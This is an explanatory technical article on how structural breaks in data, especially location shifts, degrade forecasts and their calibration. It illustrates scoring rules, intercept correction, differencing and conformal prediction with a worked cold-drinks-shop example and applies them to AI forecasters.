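# Evaluating AI Predictions When the World Undergoes a Structural Break

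## What a structural break is and how forecasts are scored

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produces a series of data. Financial crises, pandemics, wars, new laws and new technologies can all cause one. Economists, statistical models and AI systems all learn to forecast from the past, so a break can leave them relying on patterns that no longer hold. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) quotes economists who were already warning in October 1941 that the relations of 1935–39 might no longer exist at all.

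AI systems now forecast political events, economic series, the weather and the consequences of a robot's actions. People usually justify trusting such a system by how accurate its past forecasts were and how well its stated confidence matched what happened. After a structural break, that record may be a less reliable guide to the accuracy of the system's future forecasts.

### Breaks, location shifts and misspecified models

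The data-generating process is the real mechanism that produces the observed data. Nobody knows it fully outside a simulation. As an everyday example, consider a shop that sells cold drinks. Suppose that it sells 200 bottles on an average day, and that each degree above the average temperature of 15 °C adds 4 more:

sales = 200 + 4 × (temperature − 15) + random variation

Then a rival opens across the road and takes 60 sales a day, whatever the weather. The 200 in the equation becomes 140 and stays there. This is a structural break, and more specifically a location shift, meaning a break that changes the long-run mean of the variable being forecast. Castle and colleagues write the same thing in general form, with θ₀ for the mean, z for an input, κ for that input's own mean and ε for the random part:

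yₜ = θ₀ + β(zₜ₋₁ − κ) + εₜ

A location shift is a change in θ₀. If an owner keeps using the old equation, her daily forecasts will be 60 bottles too high on average until she updates θ₀.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the model and the data-generating process, such as an omitted variable. An owner who has never recorded the temperature and forecasts 200 bottles every day has a misspecified model. Her forecasts are less precise than they could be, but they are right on average as long as nothing changes. Unlike a structural break, which is an event, misspecification can last for years in a stable world.

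Some breaks don't change the mean. If customers came to care less about heat, so that each degree added 2 bottles instead of 4, average sales would stay at 200. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, call this kind of change a "stochastic break" and note that it can be hard to detect and may have no noticeable effect on forecast accuracy.

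They also argue that a break depends as much on the model as on the process. Their example is an autoregression, a model that forecasts a series from its own past values, in a world where the true coefficients change at some date. A model with constant coefficients has a break at that date. Adding a variable that equals 0 before the date and 1 after it, and interacting it with every other term, produces a larger model whose coefficients are constant throughout, so it has no break. The shop owner could do the same by adding a column headed "rival open". This is hard to do in time, because breaks are generally easier to understand in retrospect than when they happen.

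Forecast failure means that forecasts are significantly less accurate than the forecaster had reason to expect. Forecast breakdown is a narrower term, meaning that a model's loss is significantly higher on new data than on the data used to fit it. Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. For example, if the shop's sales became more erratic around the same mean, with the same response to heat, an owner who assumed constant variability would see her forecasts get worse even though every coefficient in her equation was still correct.

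### Covariate shift and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers use separate terms for change. They divide a forecasting problem into inputs, X, and an outcome, Y, and write P(X) for the distribution of the inputs and P(Y | X) for the distribution of the outcome given the inputs. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the standard definitions. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same, as when an engineer replaces a sensor. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same, as may happen after an outside intervention or a change of regime.

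It is tempting to equate the location shift with one of these, but the two vocabularies cut across each other. Economists ask whether the mean of the outcome has moved. Machine-learning researchers ask whether the relation between inputs and outcome has moved. All four combinations can occur at the shop, if temperature is the input:

| Lasting change at the shop | Average sales | Econometric term | Machine-learning term |
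|---|---|---|---|
| A rival takes 60 sales a day in all weathers | Fall from 200 to 140 | Location shift | Concept shift |
| The climate warms by 5 °C and customers respond to heat as before | Rise from 200 to 220 | Location shift | Covariate shift |
| Each extra degree adds 2 sales instead of 4 | Stay at 200 | Break without a location shift | Concept shift |
| Temperatures swing more widely around 15 °C | Stay at 200 | Break without a location shift | Covariate shift |

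Usage also varies within machine learning. Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, use "temporal shift" for changes in the distribution of the series itself, including its mean, and "concept drift" for changes in P(Y | X). The rival's arrival lowers the mean of the sales series, but it doesn't meet their formal definition of a temporal shift, which requires P(Y | X) to stay the same, because the shop now sells less at any given temperature. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) classes a drifting intercept, the constant term in the equation, as a change in P(Y | X). It reserves "structural break" for a sudden jump. In its simulated data, the intercept jumps from 0 to 4 and the scale of the noise from 1 to 1.8 at the same time.

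Many forecasting models use past outcomes as inputs, so a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can also change P(X), the distribution of inputs. On the rival's second day of business, the inputs already include the first day's poor sales.

Omitted variables further blur the line between covariate shift and concept shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the frequency of changes in P(Y | X) in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders. If the shop's climate warms, an owner with a thermometer faces a covariate shift, and her equation still works. An owner without one sees the same calendar days produce different sales, which to her is a concept shift. *Black-Mamba* (2026) draws the corresponding distinction for forecasting in general, between variation that the observed inputs already explain and drift that remains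 after the model has accounted for them. This is close to Clements and Hendry's point about the "rival open" column. Misspecification has no counterpart among the shift terms because it is a standing fault, not a change.

Conditions are "out of distribution" when the training data contains few or no examples of them. A 42 °C day may be out of distribution for the shop even though the mechanism is intact. The mechanism can also change in ordinary weather, as it would if the rival opened.

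### Calibration, coverage and scoring rules

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For a yes-or-no event, a calibrated forecaster satisfies

P(event happens | stated probability is p) = p

for every p that the forecaster uses. Suppose that on 50 different days the owner gives an 80% chance of selling more than 180 bottles. If sales exceed 180 on 40 of those days, she is calibrated at that level. If they do so on only 30, the gap is 20 percentage points. Averaging such gaps over all levels, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the expected calibration error that many machine-learning papers report.

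For numerical forecasts the usual check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated prediction intervals. With lower limits L, upper limits U and n outcomes y,

coverage = (number of cases with L ≤ y ≤ U) / n

Suppose the owner forecasts each day's sales with a 90% interval of 160 to 240 bottles. If sales fall inside the interval on 18 of 20 days, coverage is 90%, which matches the stated level. If they fall inside on only 4 of the 20 days after the rival opens, coverage is 20%.

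Calibration and coverage are not enough to identify a good forecaster. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning can be well calibrated and still useless for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, follow the common principle that a forecast should be as sharp as possible, meaning as concentrated as possible, subject to being calibrated. Proper scoring rules assess both qualities in one number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, state the defining condition for a score S where lower is better. If a forecaster believes the distribution Q, then for every alternative report P the expected scores satisfy

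S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

so that no report has a better expected score than the honest one.

The simplest example is the Brier score, for an event coded y = 1 if it happens and y = 0 if it does not:

Brier = (p − y)²

A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% therefore expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% or retreating to 60% would raise the expected score to 0.20.

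Pinball loss applies to a quantile, a value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability τ. For a quantile forecast q,

pinball = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

If the owner's 90% quantile is 240 bottles, the penalty is 0.9 × 10 = 9 when sales are 250 but only 0.1 × 10 = 1 when sales are 230. This asymmetry makes the 90% quantile, rather than the median, the best answer.

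The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers an entire forecast distribution. Let F(z) be the stated probability that the outcome is at most z, and let 1{z ≥ y} equal 1 when z is at least the actual outcome and 0 otherwise. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Suppose the owner forecasts a 50% chance of selling exactly 180 bottles and a 50% chance of selling exactly 220. F is 0 below 180, 0.5 from 180 up to 220, and 1 from 220 upward. If sales are 200, the integrand is 0.25 between 180 and 220, so the CRPS is 40 × 0.25 = 10. If sales are 140, the range from 140 to 180 adds 40 × 1 and the range from 180 to 220 adds 40 × 0.25, for a total of 50. The score is in bottles, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error.

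The three scores are closely related. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that CRPS is the Brier score integrated over every possible threshold, and *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) gives the equivalent form as twice the pinball loss integrated over all quantile levels. But for a given forecast, the Brier score for "more than 180 bottles" is the same whether the shop sells 179 or 20, while CRPS grows as sales move further from the forecast. Different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so any claim about reliability depends on the score chosen.

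### Four kinds of AI system

Language-model forecasters are large language models that answer natural-language questions about the future. They output either a probability for a yes-or-no event or several quantiles for a number. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, for instance, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked for the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles and joined them with straight lines to compute CRPS.

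A time-series foundation model is pretrained on many series and then applied to a new one without refitting. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four types of output: single values, quantiles, the parameters of a distribution for each future step, and sampled paths through the whole period. It reports that two-thirds of recent models produce only single values or distribution parameters. The type of output limits which risks can be estimated in a crisis. A model trained to produce quantiles from 10% to 90% gives no reliable estimate of the 1% worst case. Separate distributions for each of the next five days do not determine the chance of a given cumulative loss, because bad days may cluster.

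AI weather models learn how the atmosphere changes by training on records of past weather, and they output maps of future temperature, wind and other quantities. Some produce an ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts operationally since July 2025. According to Kocsis and Baran, it runs four times a day and produces forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

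World models predict how an environment's state will change, often in response to an agent's actions. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term remains loosely defined. Some world models output the next observation, such as a video frame, and others output a compressed internal state that a planner can use. Zhu's mathematical framework assumes that the rules by which states change stay constant within each environment, and a structural break violates that assumption.

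### What a calibration figure leaves open

Calibration and coverage figures are averages over the conditions in the record. If conditions 1, 2, 3 and so on made up shares w₁, w₂, w₃ of the past cases, and the intervals had coverage c₁, c₂, c₃ in each, then

overall coverage = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Prediction intervals that contain the outcome on 900 of 1,000 days have 90% coverage, even if they miss on all 20 days that fell in heatwaves. Their coverage on the other 980 days would then be 91.8%. A condition that never occurred in the record contributes nothing to the overall figure, so coverage under that condition could be anything from 0% to 100%.

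Averages over real forecasting records do hide such differences. Rossi shows that both the Federal Reserve and a panel of professional forecasters underpredicted US inflation between 1970 and 1980 and then overpredicted it for two decades. Errors of opposite sign partly cancel in a long-run average, so Rossi recommends measuring performance over shorter periods rather than over the whole record.

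Experiments with image classifiers show that calibration can get much worse on unfamiliar data. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit classifier calibrated on two collections of images had an expected calibration error of 1.54 on images from those collections and 16.2 on a third collection. Adjusting the probabilities beforehand does not reliably help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted a standard correction for satellite-image models on clean images, and under heavy cloud the error was 0.400 without the correction and 0.403 with it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe shifts such corrections can leave a model worse calibrated than no correction. These studies tested unfamiliar images rather than economies or climates that changed over time, so the sizes of the errors do not carry over to forecasting. They do show that a model that is well calibrated in one set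 of conditions may not stay so in new ones.

A calibration figure is an average over past cases, so applying it to conditions outside those cases requires further assumptions. If only the inputs have changed, and the record contains some cases like the new ones, an evaluator can give those cases more weight and estimate the new coverage. Reweighting past inputs can't provide that estimate if the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. The evaluator then needs support from outside the record, either an argument about which parts of the mechanism stay the same or tests in which the system has already forecast through a break.

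## Why a shift in the mean ruins forecasts when a wrong model often does not

The older theory of economic forecasting assumed that the model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure stays much the same over the forecast period. If both held, the model that best fitted the past would also forecast best. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, collect evidence that the best-fitting model often doesn't forecast best. In large forecasting competitions, simple extrapolation tended to beat econometric systems. In a Norwegian comparison, rules that were a poor fit to past data gave better forecasts than the central bank's econometric model up to four quarters ahead, though the model did better at twelve.

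Clements and Hendry replaced the two assumptions with weaker ones. They assumed that models are simplified and wrong in many ways, and that economies evolve and sometimes shift abruptly. The main result of their theory is that bad forecasts come mostly from shifts in the mean, and that a wrong model is usually not enough to explain them.

### What omitted predictors cost

Castle and colleagues start from an outcome y that depends on N predictors, each observed one period earlier:

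yₜ = β₀ + Σ βᵢzᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Measuring each predictor from its mean κᵢ, as the shop's equation does with temperature, gives the same process in another form:

yₜ = θ₀ + Σ βᵢ(zᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − κᵢ) + εₜ, where θ₀ = β₀ + Σ βᵢκᵢ

Every term after θ₀, the long-run mean, now averages zero. Suppose that a forecaster knows about only the first M predictors. Her model lacks the other terms, but those terms average zero, and so does her forecast error:

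E[y − ŷ] = Σ βᵢE[zᵢ − κᵢ] + E[ε] = 0, summing over the omitted predictors

If a model omits predictors that are correlated with the ones it includes, its estimated slopes will absorb part of the omitted predictors' effect. The slopes multiply deviations from the mean, and these average zero, so the model's forecasts are still right on average.

The owner of the cold-drinks shop loses precision if she forecasts without a thermometer. Suppose that the temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C, that each degree adds 4 bottles, and that the remaining random variation has a standard deviation of 15 bottles. Her errors have a standard deviation of 15 bottles with a thermometer and √(15² + (4 × 5)²) = 25 bottles without one. If the errors are normally distributed, the 90% intervals are about ±25 and ±41 bottles, and both have 90% coverage. Comparing her new errors with her old ones when she has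 no thermometer would reveal nothing wrong, because the same process produced both.

Castle and colleagues add that leaving out a predictor with a very small effect can even improve forecasts, because the forecaster no longer has to estimate its coefficient from limited data.

They allow two exceptions. The first is that forecasts are biased if θ₀ isn't zero and the model has no constant term, because the missing part then doesn't average zero. The second concerns how people judge the forecasts. If successive errors are positively correlated and the forecaster treats them as independent, she can underestimate how large her errors ought to be. The forecasts may then fail a test although they are no worse than before. Adding more past values to the model usually removes the correlation and these false alarms, even if the model is still wrong in other ways.

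### What a shift in the mean costs

Now suppose the forecaster knows every predictor and every true coefficient, but θ₀ changes to θ₀* just as she makes her forecast. Her expected error becomes θ₀* − θ₀, however good the rest of her model is. The 60-bottle error after the rival arrives is therefore the same with or without a thermometer.

In this sense, misspecification is necessary for forecast failure but not sufficient. A model that matched the data-generating process at every date, including those after the break, would never fail, so a failure implies a mismatch at some date. But the model used by the owner without a thermometer is mismatched all along and doesn't fail while the world is stable. The other owner's exact equation matches the process until the break.

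Castle and colleagues contrast the shift in θ₀ with a case in which θ₀ stays constant while every slope and every predictor mean changes. They conclude that the forecasts then have a larger error variance but no systematic bias. A wrong slope adds no bias because it multiplies a deviation that averages zero. If each degree now adds 2 bottles instead of 4 and average sales stay at 200, the error variance of the owner with the thermometer rises from 225 to 225 + (4 − 2)² × 25 = 325. The standard deviation rises from 15 to 18, and the coverage of her 90% intervals falls to about 83%. The other owner's forecasts improve because she never used the temperature, which now matters less. The standard deviation of her errors falls from 25 to 18.

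For the predictor means, the conclusion holds only if the forecaster measures each predictor from its new mean. If she keeps the old means, her expected error is

(θ₀* − θ₀) − Σ βᵢ(κᵢ* − κᵢ)

Suppose the climate warms by 5 °C but customers get used to it, so average sales stay at 200. An owner who still treats 15 °C as the average temperature will forecast 220 bottles on an average day, which is 20 too many. If customers respond to heat as they did before, the two terms cancel and this owner's forecasts are right on average, but those of the owner without a thermometer are now 20 too low. Her forecasts left out temperature before the warming too, but they were right on average until the mean temperature changed.

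A change in slope can also move the mean by itself. The shop's equation can be written as sales = 140 + 4 × temperature. If the 4 becomes 2 and the 140 stays where it is, average sales at 15 °C fall from 200 to 170. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, study the same effect in a series that depends on its own past:

yₜ = γ + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ, with long-run mean γ / (1 − ρ)

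With the constant γ at 100, raising the slope ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the mean from 200 to 250. This induced shift can cause forecast failure just as a direct change in the constant can. Changes in slope are harmless to the average forecast only when something else keeps the mean unchanged.

### The effect on prediction intervals

Suppose that forecast errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so that a 90% interval extends 1.645σ on either side of the forecast. Let Z be a standard normal variable and Φ its cumulative distribution function. If the mean of the outcome shifts by 2σ, coverage becomes

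P(−1.645 < Z + 2 < 1.645) = Φ(−0.355) − Φ(−3.645) ≈ 36%

If the mean stays put and the standard deviation of the errors doubles, coverage becomes

P(−1.645 < 2Z < 1.645) = Φ(0.822) − Φ(−0.822) ≈ 59%

The mean squared error is 5σ² in the first case and 4σ² in the second, so the size of the change explains some of the difference in coverage, but less than half. If the standard deviation rose by a factor of 2.24, the mean squared error would also be 5σ², but coverage would still be 54%.

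After the shift, almost all the misses fall on the same side of the interval, so the errors do not average out. Over 20 independent forecasts, the average error would be about 2σ, give or take 0.22σ. If the standard deviation had doubled instead, the average error would be about zero, give or take 0.45σ. Someone who orders a month's stock from the daily forecasts would end up with a storeroom full of unsold bottles after the shift, but would hardly notice the doubled standard deviation.

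A more precise model can lose more coverage than a crude one. The rival takes 60 bottles, which is 4 standard deviations of forecast error for the owner with the thermometer and 2.4 for the owner without it. Coverage falls from 90% to about 1% for the owner with the thermometer and to about 23% for the other, because the thermometer had made the intervals narrower. The owner with the thermometer still has slightly better point forecasts, with a mean squared error of 3,825 against 4,225. Good calibration and sharp intervals before a break are therefore little help in predicting which of two models will have better coverage after it.

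### A taxonomy of forecast errors

Clements and Hendry (2006), in *Forecasting with Breaks*, set out taxonomies of everything that can make a forecast differ from the outcome. In their 2010 paper, they describe seven sources of forecast error in words and stress that the list applies to any form of model. The table below lists the seven with examples from the shop.

| Source of error | Example | Average error |
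|---|---|---|
| Location shift after the data used to build the model | A rival takes 60 sales a day | Not zero |
| Break in the slopes | Each degree adds 2 sales instead of 4 | Zero if the mean stays the same |
| Wrong constant, trend or past shift in the model | The owner averages sales from before and after the rival opened | Not zero |
| Wrong or missing predictors | The owner has no thermometer | Zero while the predictors' means are stable |
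| Mismeasured data | The till fails to record some of yesterday's sales | Often not zero if the latest figure is wrong |
| Estimation from limited data | The owner estimates the effect of heat from 30 days of records | Usually close to zero |
| Random variation that nobody could have forecast | A coach party stops at the shop | Zero |

Sources of forecast error that average zero make forecasts less precise, while those with a nonzero average make them repeatedly wrong in the same direction. In their earlier list of nine sources, Hendry and Clements also include changes in the error variance and the accumulation of errors over long horizons. They rank shifts in constants and trends as the most damaging, citing theory, simulations and empirical evidence.

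Clements and Hendry point out that the breaks that harm forecasts most are also the easiest to detect afterwards, because they produce a run of errors in one direction. A change in the slopes is harder to notice but can still lead to bad decisions. For example, an owner who believes that each degree sells 4 more bottles may buy a second fridge before a heatwave, even though the true figure has fallen to 2.

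### Models that keep returning to the old mean

Many forecasting models expect a variable to move part of the way back towards its long-run mean whenever it strays. Economists call them equilibrium-correcting. The simplest version is

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = −a(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

where μ is the long-run mean and a is the share of the gap that closes in each period. If the mean changes to μ*, the true expected change is −a(yₜ₋₁ − μ*), while the model still forecasts −a(yₜ₋₁ − μ). The difference is a(μ* − μ) in every period, no matter how long ago the break happened.

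Suppose that the shop's customers change their habits gradually, so that half of any gap between sales and their long-run mean closes each day. The rival lowers that mean from 200 to 140. Leaving out random variation, sales and three kinds of next-day forecast would develop like this, with the forecast error in brackets:

| Day after the rival opens | Sales | Equilibrium-correcting model | Previous day's sales | Differenced model |
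|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 200 (−30) | 200 (−30) | 200 (−30) |
| 2 | 155 | 185 (−30) | 170 (−15) | 155 (0) |
| 3 | 147.5 | 177.5 (−30) | 155 (−7.5) | 147.5 (0) |
| 4 | 143.75 | 173.75 (−30) | 147.5 (−3.75) | 143.75 (0) |

From the second day onward, the equilibrium-correcting model forecasts a recovery while sales are still falling, because it treats the new level as a temporary departure from the old one. New data does not help as long as μ is fixed at 200. The last two columns show the remedies described below.

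The problem affects a large class of models. Castle and colleagues include ordinary regressions, vector autoregressions (which forecast several series from the past values of all of them) and cointegrated systems (which contain long-run relations between trending series). Clements and Hendry add the standard volatility models, which pull the forecast variance back towards a long-run level. If that level shifts, prediction intervals can be the wrong width until forecasters revise the model.

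A British law of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on chequing accounts, which made it cheaper to keep money in them. Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, examined a model of money demand that still used the market interest rate as the cost of holding money. The model made 20 one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 1984 to 1989. Almost none of the outcomes fell within two standard errors of the forecast, and the model forecast a large fall during the largest rise on record. A second model, which subtracted the interest paid on the accounts from the market rate, forecast well over the same period. The law had shifted the mean relative to the first model but not the second.

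### Intercept correction and differencing

Nobody can correct a forecast for an unforeseen shift that happens after its publication, but forecasters can avoid repeating the error. Methods called robust devices help by adapting quickly after a location shift, though their forecasts are noisier.

Intercept correction adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. Let δ = θ₀* − θ₀ be the size of the shift, and suppose that the model is right in every other respect and that the random errors are independent with variance σ². The latest error was δ + ε_T. Without a correction, the next would be δ + ε_T₊₁. With it, the next error is

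(δ + ε_T₊₁) − (δ + ε_T) = ε_T₊₁ − ε_T

The correction cancels the shift, so the average error is zero. The error variance is 2σ² instead of σ², because the correction brings yesterday's random error into today's forecast. If the shop sells 70 bottles fewer than forecast on the rival's first full day, 60 because of the rival and 10 by chance, the owner will subtract 70 from the next day's forecast, which is 10 too many.

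The uncorrected mean squared error is δ² + σ² and the corrected one is 2σ², so the correction reduces the error whenever the shift is larger than one standard deviation. If there has been no shift, the correction doubles the variance, and a 90% interval of the old width will cover only about 76% of outcomes. Averaging the last m errors lowers the variance to (1 + 1/m)σ², or 1.25σ² for four errors, but takes m periods to absorb the shift fully. Castle and colleagues compare robust devices to insurance, whose value depends on how often shifts occur and how large they are.

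Differencing means working with changes from one period to the next instead of levels. If the mean of a series moves from μ₁ to μ₂ on some date, the change on that date contains a jump of μ₂ − μ₁, and later changes contain no trace of it. For a model with one predictor, the differenced forecast is

ŷ_T₊₁ = y_T + β(z_T − z_T₋₁)

Neither θ₀ nor κ appears in it, so neither can be out of date. The forecaster can still estimate β from the original model. Adding and subtracting θ₀ and βκ shows how close this is to the previous device:

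ŷ_T₊₁ = [θ₀ + β(z_T − κ)] + [y_T − θ₀ − β(z_T₋₁ − κ)]

The first bracket is the original model's forecast and the second is its latest error, so differencing a fitted model this way is the same as intercept correction. Castle and colleagues show that this also holds for systems of several variables. In the table of shop sales, the differenced model misses once and is then right on average.

A cruder version drops the predictors and repeats the latest value or, for a growing series, the latest growth rate. Clements and Hendry explain that this rule succeeds without containing any economics because the latest change comes from the current economy, so it already reflects every break and every variable that the forecaster has left out. They also concede that such a rule follows outcomes rather than really forecasting them.

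In the money-demand forecasts, differencing the failed model removed the systematic underprediction but widened the forecast intervals. Repeating the latest growth rate gave an average error of −0.01%, compared with 0.9% for the well-specified model, but its errors had a standard deviation of 2.25%, compared with 1.19%. This comparison somewhat favors the well-specified model, because Hendry let it use some data from the quarter it was forecasting. Castle and colleagues report a similar trade-off in UK output forecasts for 2008 to 2011.

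A model can also become a robust device by accident. Castle, Doornik and Hendry fitted a simple autoregression to monthly UK output for 2019 and 2020, including the pandemic lockdowns, and used it to forecast from January 2021 to June 2022. It forecast well despite fitting the lockdowns very badly. Adding terms for the sudden drops and recoveries greatly improved the fit but produced bad forecasts. Castle and colleagues explain that leaving shifts out of a model pushes the estimate of ρ towards 1. When ρ equals 1, the model forecasts from the latest value and doesn't return to an old mean. A model that fits a period with breaks poorly may therefore still forecast well.

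Robust devices can also make forecasts worse. A single bad forecast may reflect a recording error instead of a break, and the two look the same after one observation. If the till missed 60 sales yesterday, an intercept correction will wrongly lower today's forecast by 60 bottles. Waiting for more data helps tell them apart, but it prolongs the bias if the break is real.

Hendry and Clements warn against concluding from the competitions that simple models are best. A straight-line trend is simple but does badly after a shift, because it keeps its old intercept and slope. The winning methods did well because they adapted, and most adaptive methods so far have happened to be simple.

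### Breaks without failure and failure without breaks

The theory explains why some breaks do more harm than others. It does not follow that an evaluator can look for breaks in a model's coefficients and infer from them whether its forecasts have become worse. In one of Rossi's examples, the outcome depends on a predictor x through a coefficient that changes over time:

yₜ = βₜxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Both x and ε are independent and average zero. The forecaster believes that y is unpredictable and always forecasts zero. Her expected squared error is

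Var(εₜ) + βₜ² Var(xₜ₋₁)

Suppose that before the break β is 0 and the variance of ε is 5, and that afterwards β is 2 and the variances of x and ε are both 1. The forecaster's expected squared error is 5 before the break and 1 + 4 × 1 = 5 after it, even though the series has gone from unpredictable to largely predictable. Someone who had noticed the role of x could now achieve an expected squared error of 1.

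A break in the coefficients is therefore not sufficient for a change in accuracy, and the case of the shop's more erratic sales showed that it is not necessary either. This is consistent with Clements and Hendry, because the mean of y is zero throughout Rossi's example, so there is no location shift. A location shift would add its square to the expected squared error unless some other change offset it. Rossi advises testing the forecasts themselves instead of the coefficients.

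### What carries over to neural networks

Most of the algebra above is linear. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, wrote that an extension to non-linear relations seemed feasible but awaited formal development. His 2005 paper goes part of the way, with a decomposition for functions of any shape. Let I be all the information that matters for the outcome and J the part that the forecaster has. Let f be the expected outcome given I, let g be the expected outcome given J, and let ψ be the forecaster's model. Leaving aside errors in the data and in estimation, the error of a one-step forecast is

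ε_T₊₁ + [f_T₊₁(I) − g_T₊₁(J)] + [g_T₊₁(J) − g_T(J)] + [g_T(J) − ψ(J)]

The first bracket is the error caused by missing information. It averages zero whatever the shape of f, because g is by definition the average of f given what the forecaster knows. The second bracket is the error caused by a break, and it is systematic if the break moves the mean. Both results hold for neural networks as well as regressions. A network with fixed weights and inputs that do not reflect the shift will make the same average error as the shop owner who keeps 200 in her equation.

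The last bracket measures how well the model approximates g, and a poor approximation does less harm in a linear world. If a network has an adjustable constant in its output and training minimises the squared error completely, its errors on the training data average zero, as in a regression. But this may be only because errors in some conditions offset errors in others. A change in the mix of conditions can then make the average error nonzero, even when the mean of every input stays the same.

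Suppose the temperature at the shop is either 10 °C or 20 °C, equally often, and average sales are 180 and 220 bottles. The line 200 + 4 × (temperature − 15) fits both points perfectly, but average sales are actually 180 bottles up to 15 °C and rise by 8 for each degree above that. Now the weather becomes more extreme, with temperatures of 5 °C and 25 °C, equally often. The average temperature is still 15 °C and customers behave as before, but average sales are now 180 bottles on cold days and 260 on hot ones. The line gives 160 and 240, which is 20 too low both times. If the true relation were linear, wider swings around the same mean would cause no bias. A neural network can learn such a bend, but only if its training data contains enough days on both sides of it.

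Intercept correction works for any forecast whose latest error resembles the next one, whether or not the model is linear. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, it doubles the error variance, just as it does for a linear model. It works less well if the size of the shift depends on the conditions. If a rival took 30% of sales instead of a fixed 60 bottles, the shop would lose 54 bottles on a day when it would have sold 180 and 66 on a day when it would have sold 220, so yesterday's error would be the wrong correction whenever the weather changed.

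Clements and Hendry argue that any model that corrects towards an equilibrium mean will make systematically biased forecasts after that mean shifts. In the linear equation the error is a constant a(μ* − μ), but a network's error may grow or shrink as the series moves into a range that its training data did not cover. A network that receives recent values as input may have learned to pull its forecasts towards an old average, or to stay close to the latest value, as a robust device does. Networks of the two kinds can have similar accuracy on a record without shifts, so an evaluator would need forecasts made after a shift to tell them apart.

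## What coverage guarantees are worth after a break

The prediction intervals in the shop examples assumed normally distributed errors. Conformal prediction builds intervals without that assumption and works with any forecasting model, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. Its coverage is mathematically guaranteed only if future errors resemble past ones, and a structural break can make them differ.

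### How conformal prediction works

In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the forecaster records the size of the model's error on each of n past cases that she did not use to fit it. She sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the share of misses she will accept. Her interval for the next case extends that far on either side of the model's forecast.

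Suppose the shop owner sets aside 99 days and wants 90% coverage. She then needs the 90th smallest error. If that error is 25 bottles and the model forecasts 210 for tomorrow, the interval is 185 to 235.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally likely. If the 99 old errors and tomorrow's error are exchangeable, tomorrow's is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It lies within the interval if it takes one of the first 90, so the probability of coverage is 90%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the general result that coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two errors are equal, below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

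This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. An owner whose model always forecasts zero bottles would get intervals of roughly −232 to 232, which have 90% coverage but give her almost no information.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 days that she might have set aside. An unlucky set gives intervals that are too narrow. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) quotes a bound for independent data from one distribution. Under that bound, with 99 past errors, the average gap between actual coverage and 90% is at most about 6 percentage points.

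Barber and colleagues show how exchangeability affects coverage, using 3,444 observations of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 85.2% of outcomes when the data stayed in their original order and 89.9% after a random shuffle, which makes any data set exchangeable.

The shop's errors stop being exchangeable when the rival opens. Errors after that day average 60 bottles, so nearly every one ranks above all 99 old errors. The interval still extends only 25 bottles each way, so coverage falls to about 1%, as it did for the intervals that assumed normal errors.

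### The bound on lost coverage

Barber and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee that holds for any data:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is the weight on past error i, which is 1/(n + 1) in the ordinary method. The term dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole list of errors and its distribution after error i and the new error swap places. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the errors are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of error i and the new error.

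The bound is useful when the change is slight. If that distance is 0.02 for each of the 99 past errors, coverage is at least 86%. On the rival's first day the distance is about 0.94, which makes the bound negative, so it guarantees nothing about coverage.

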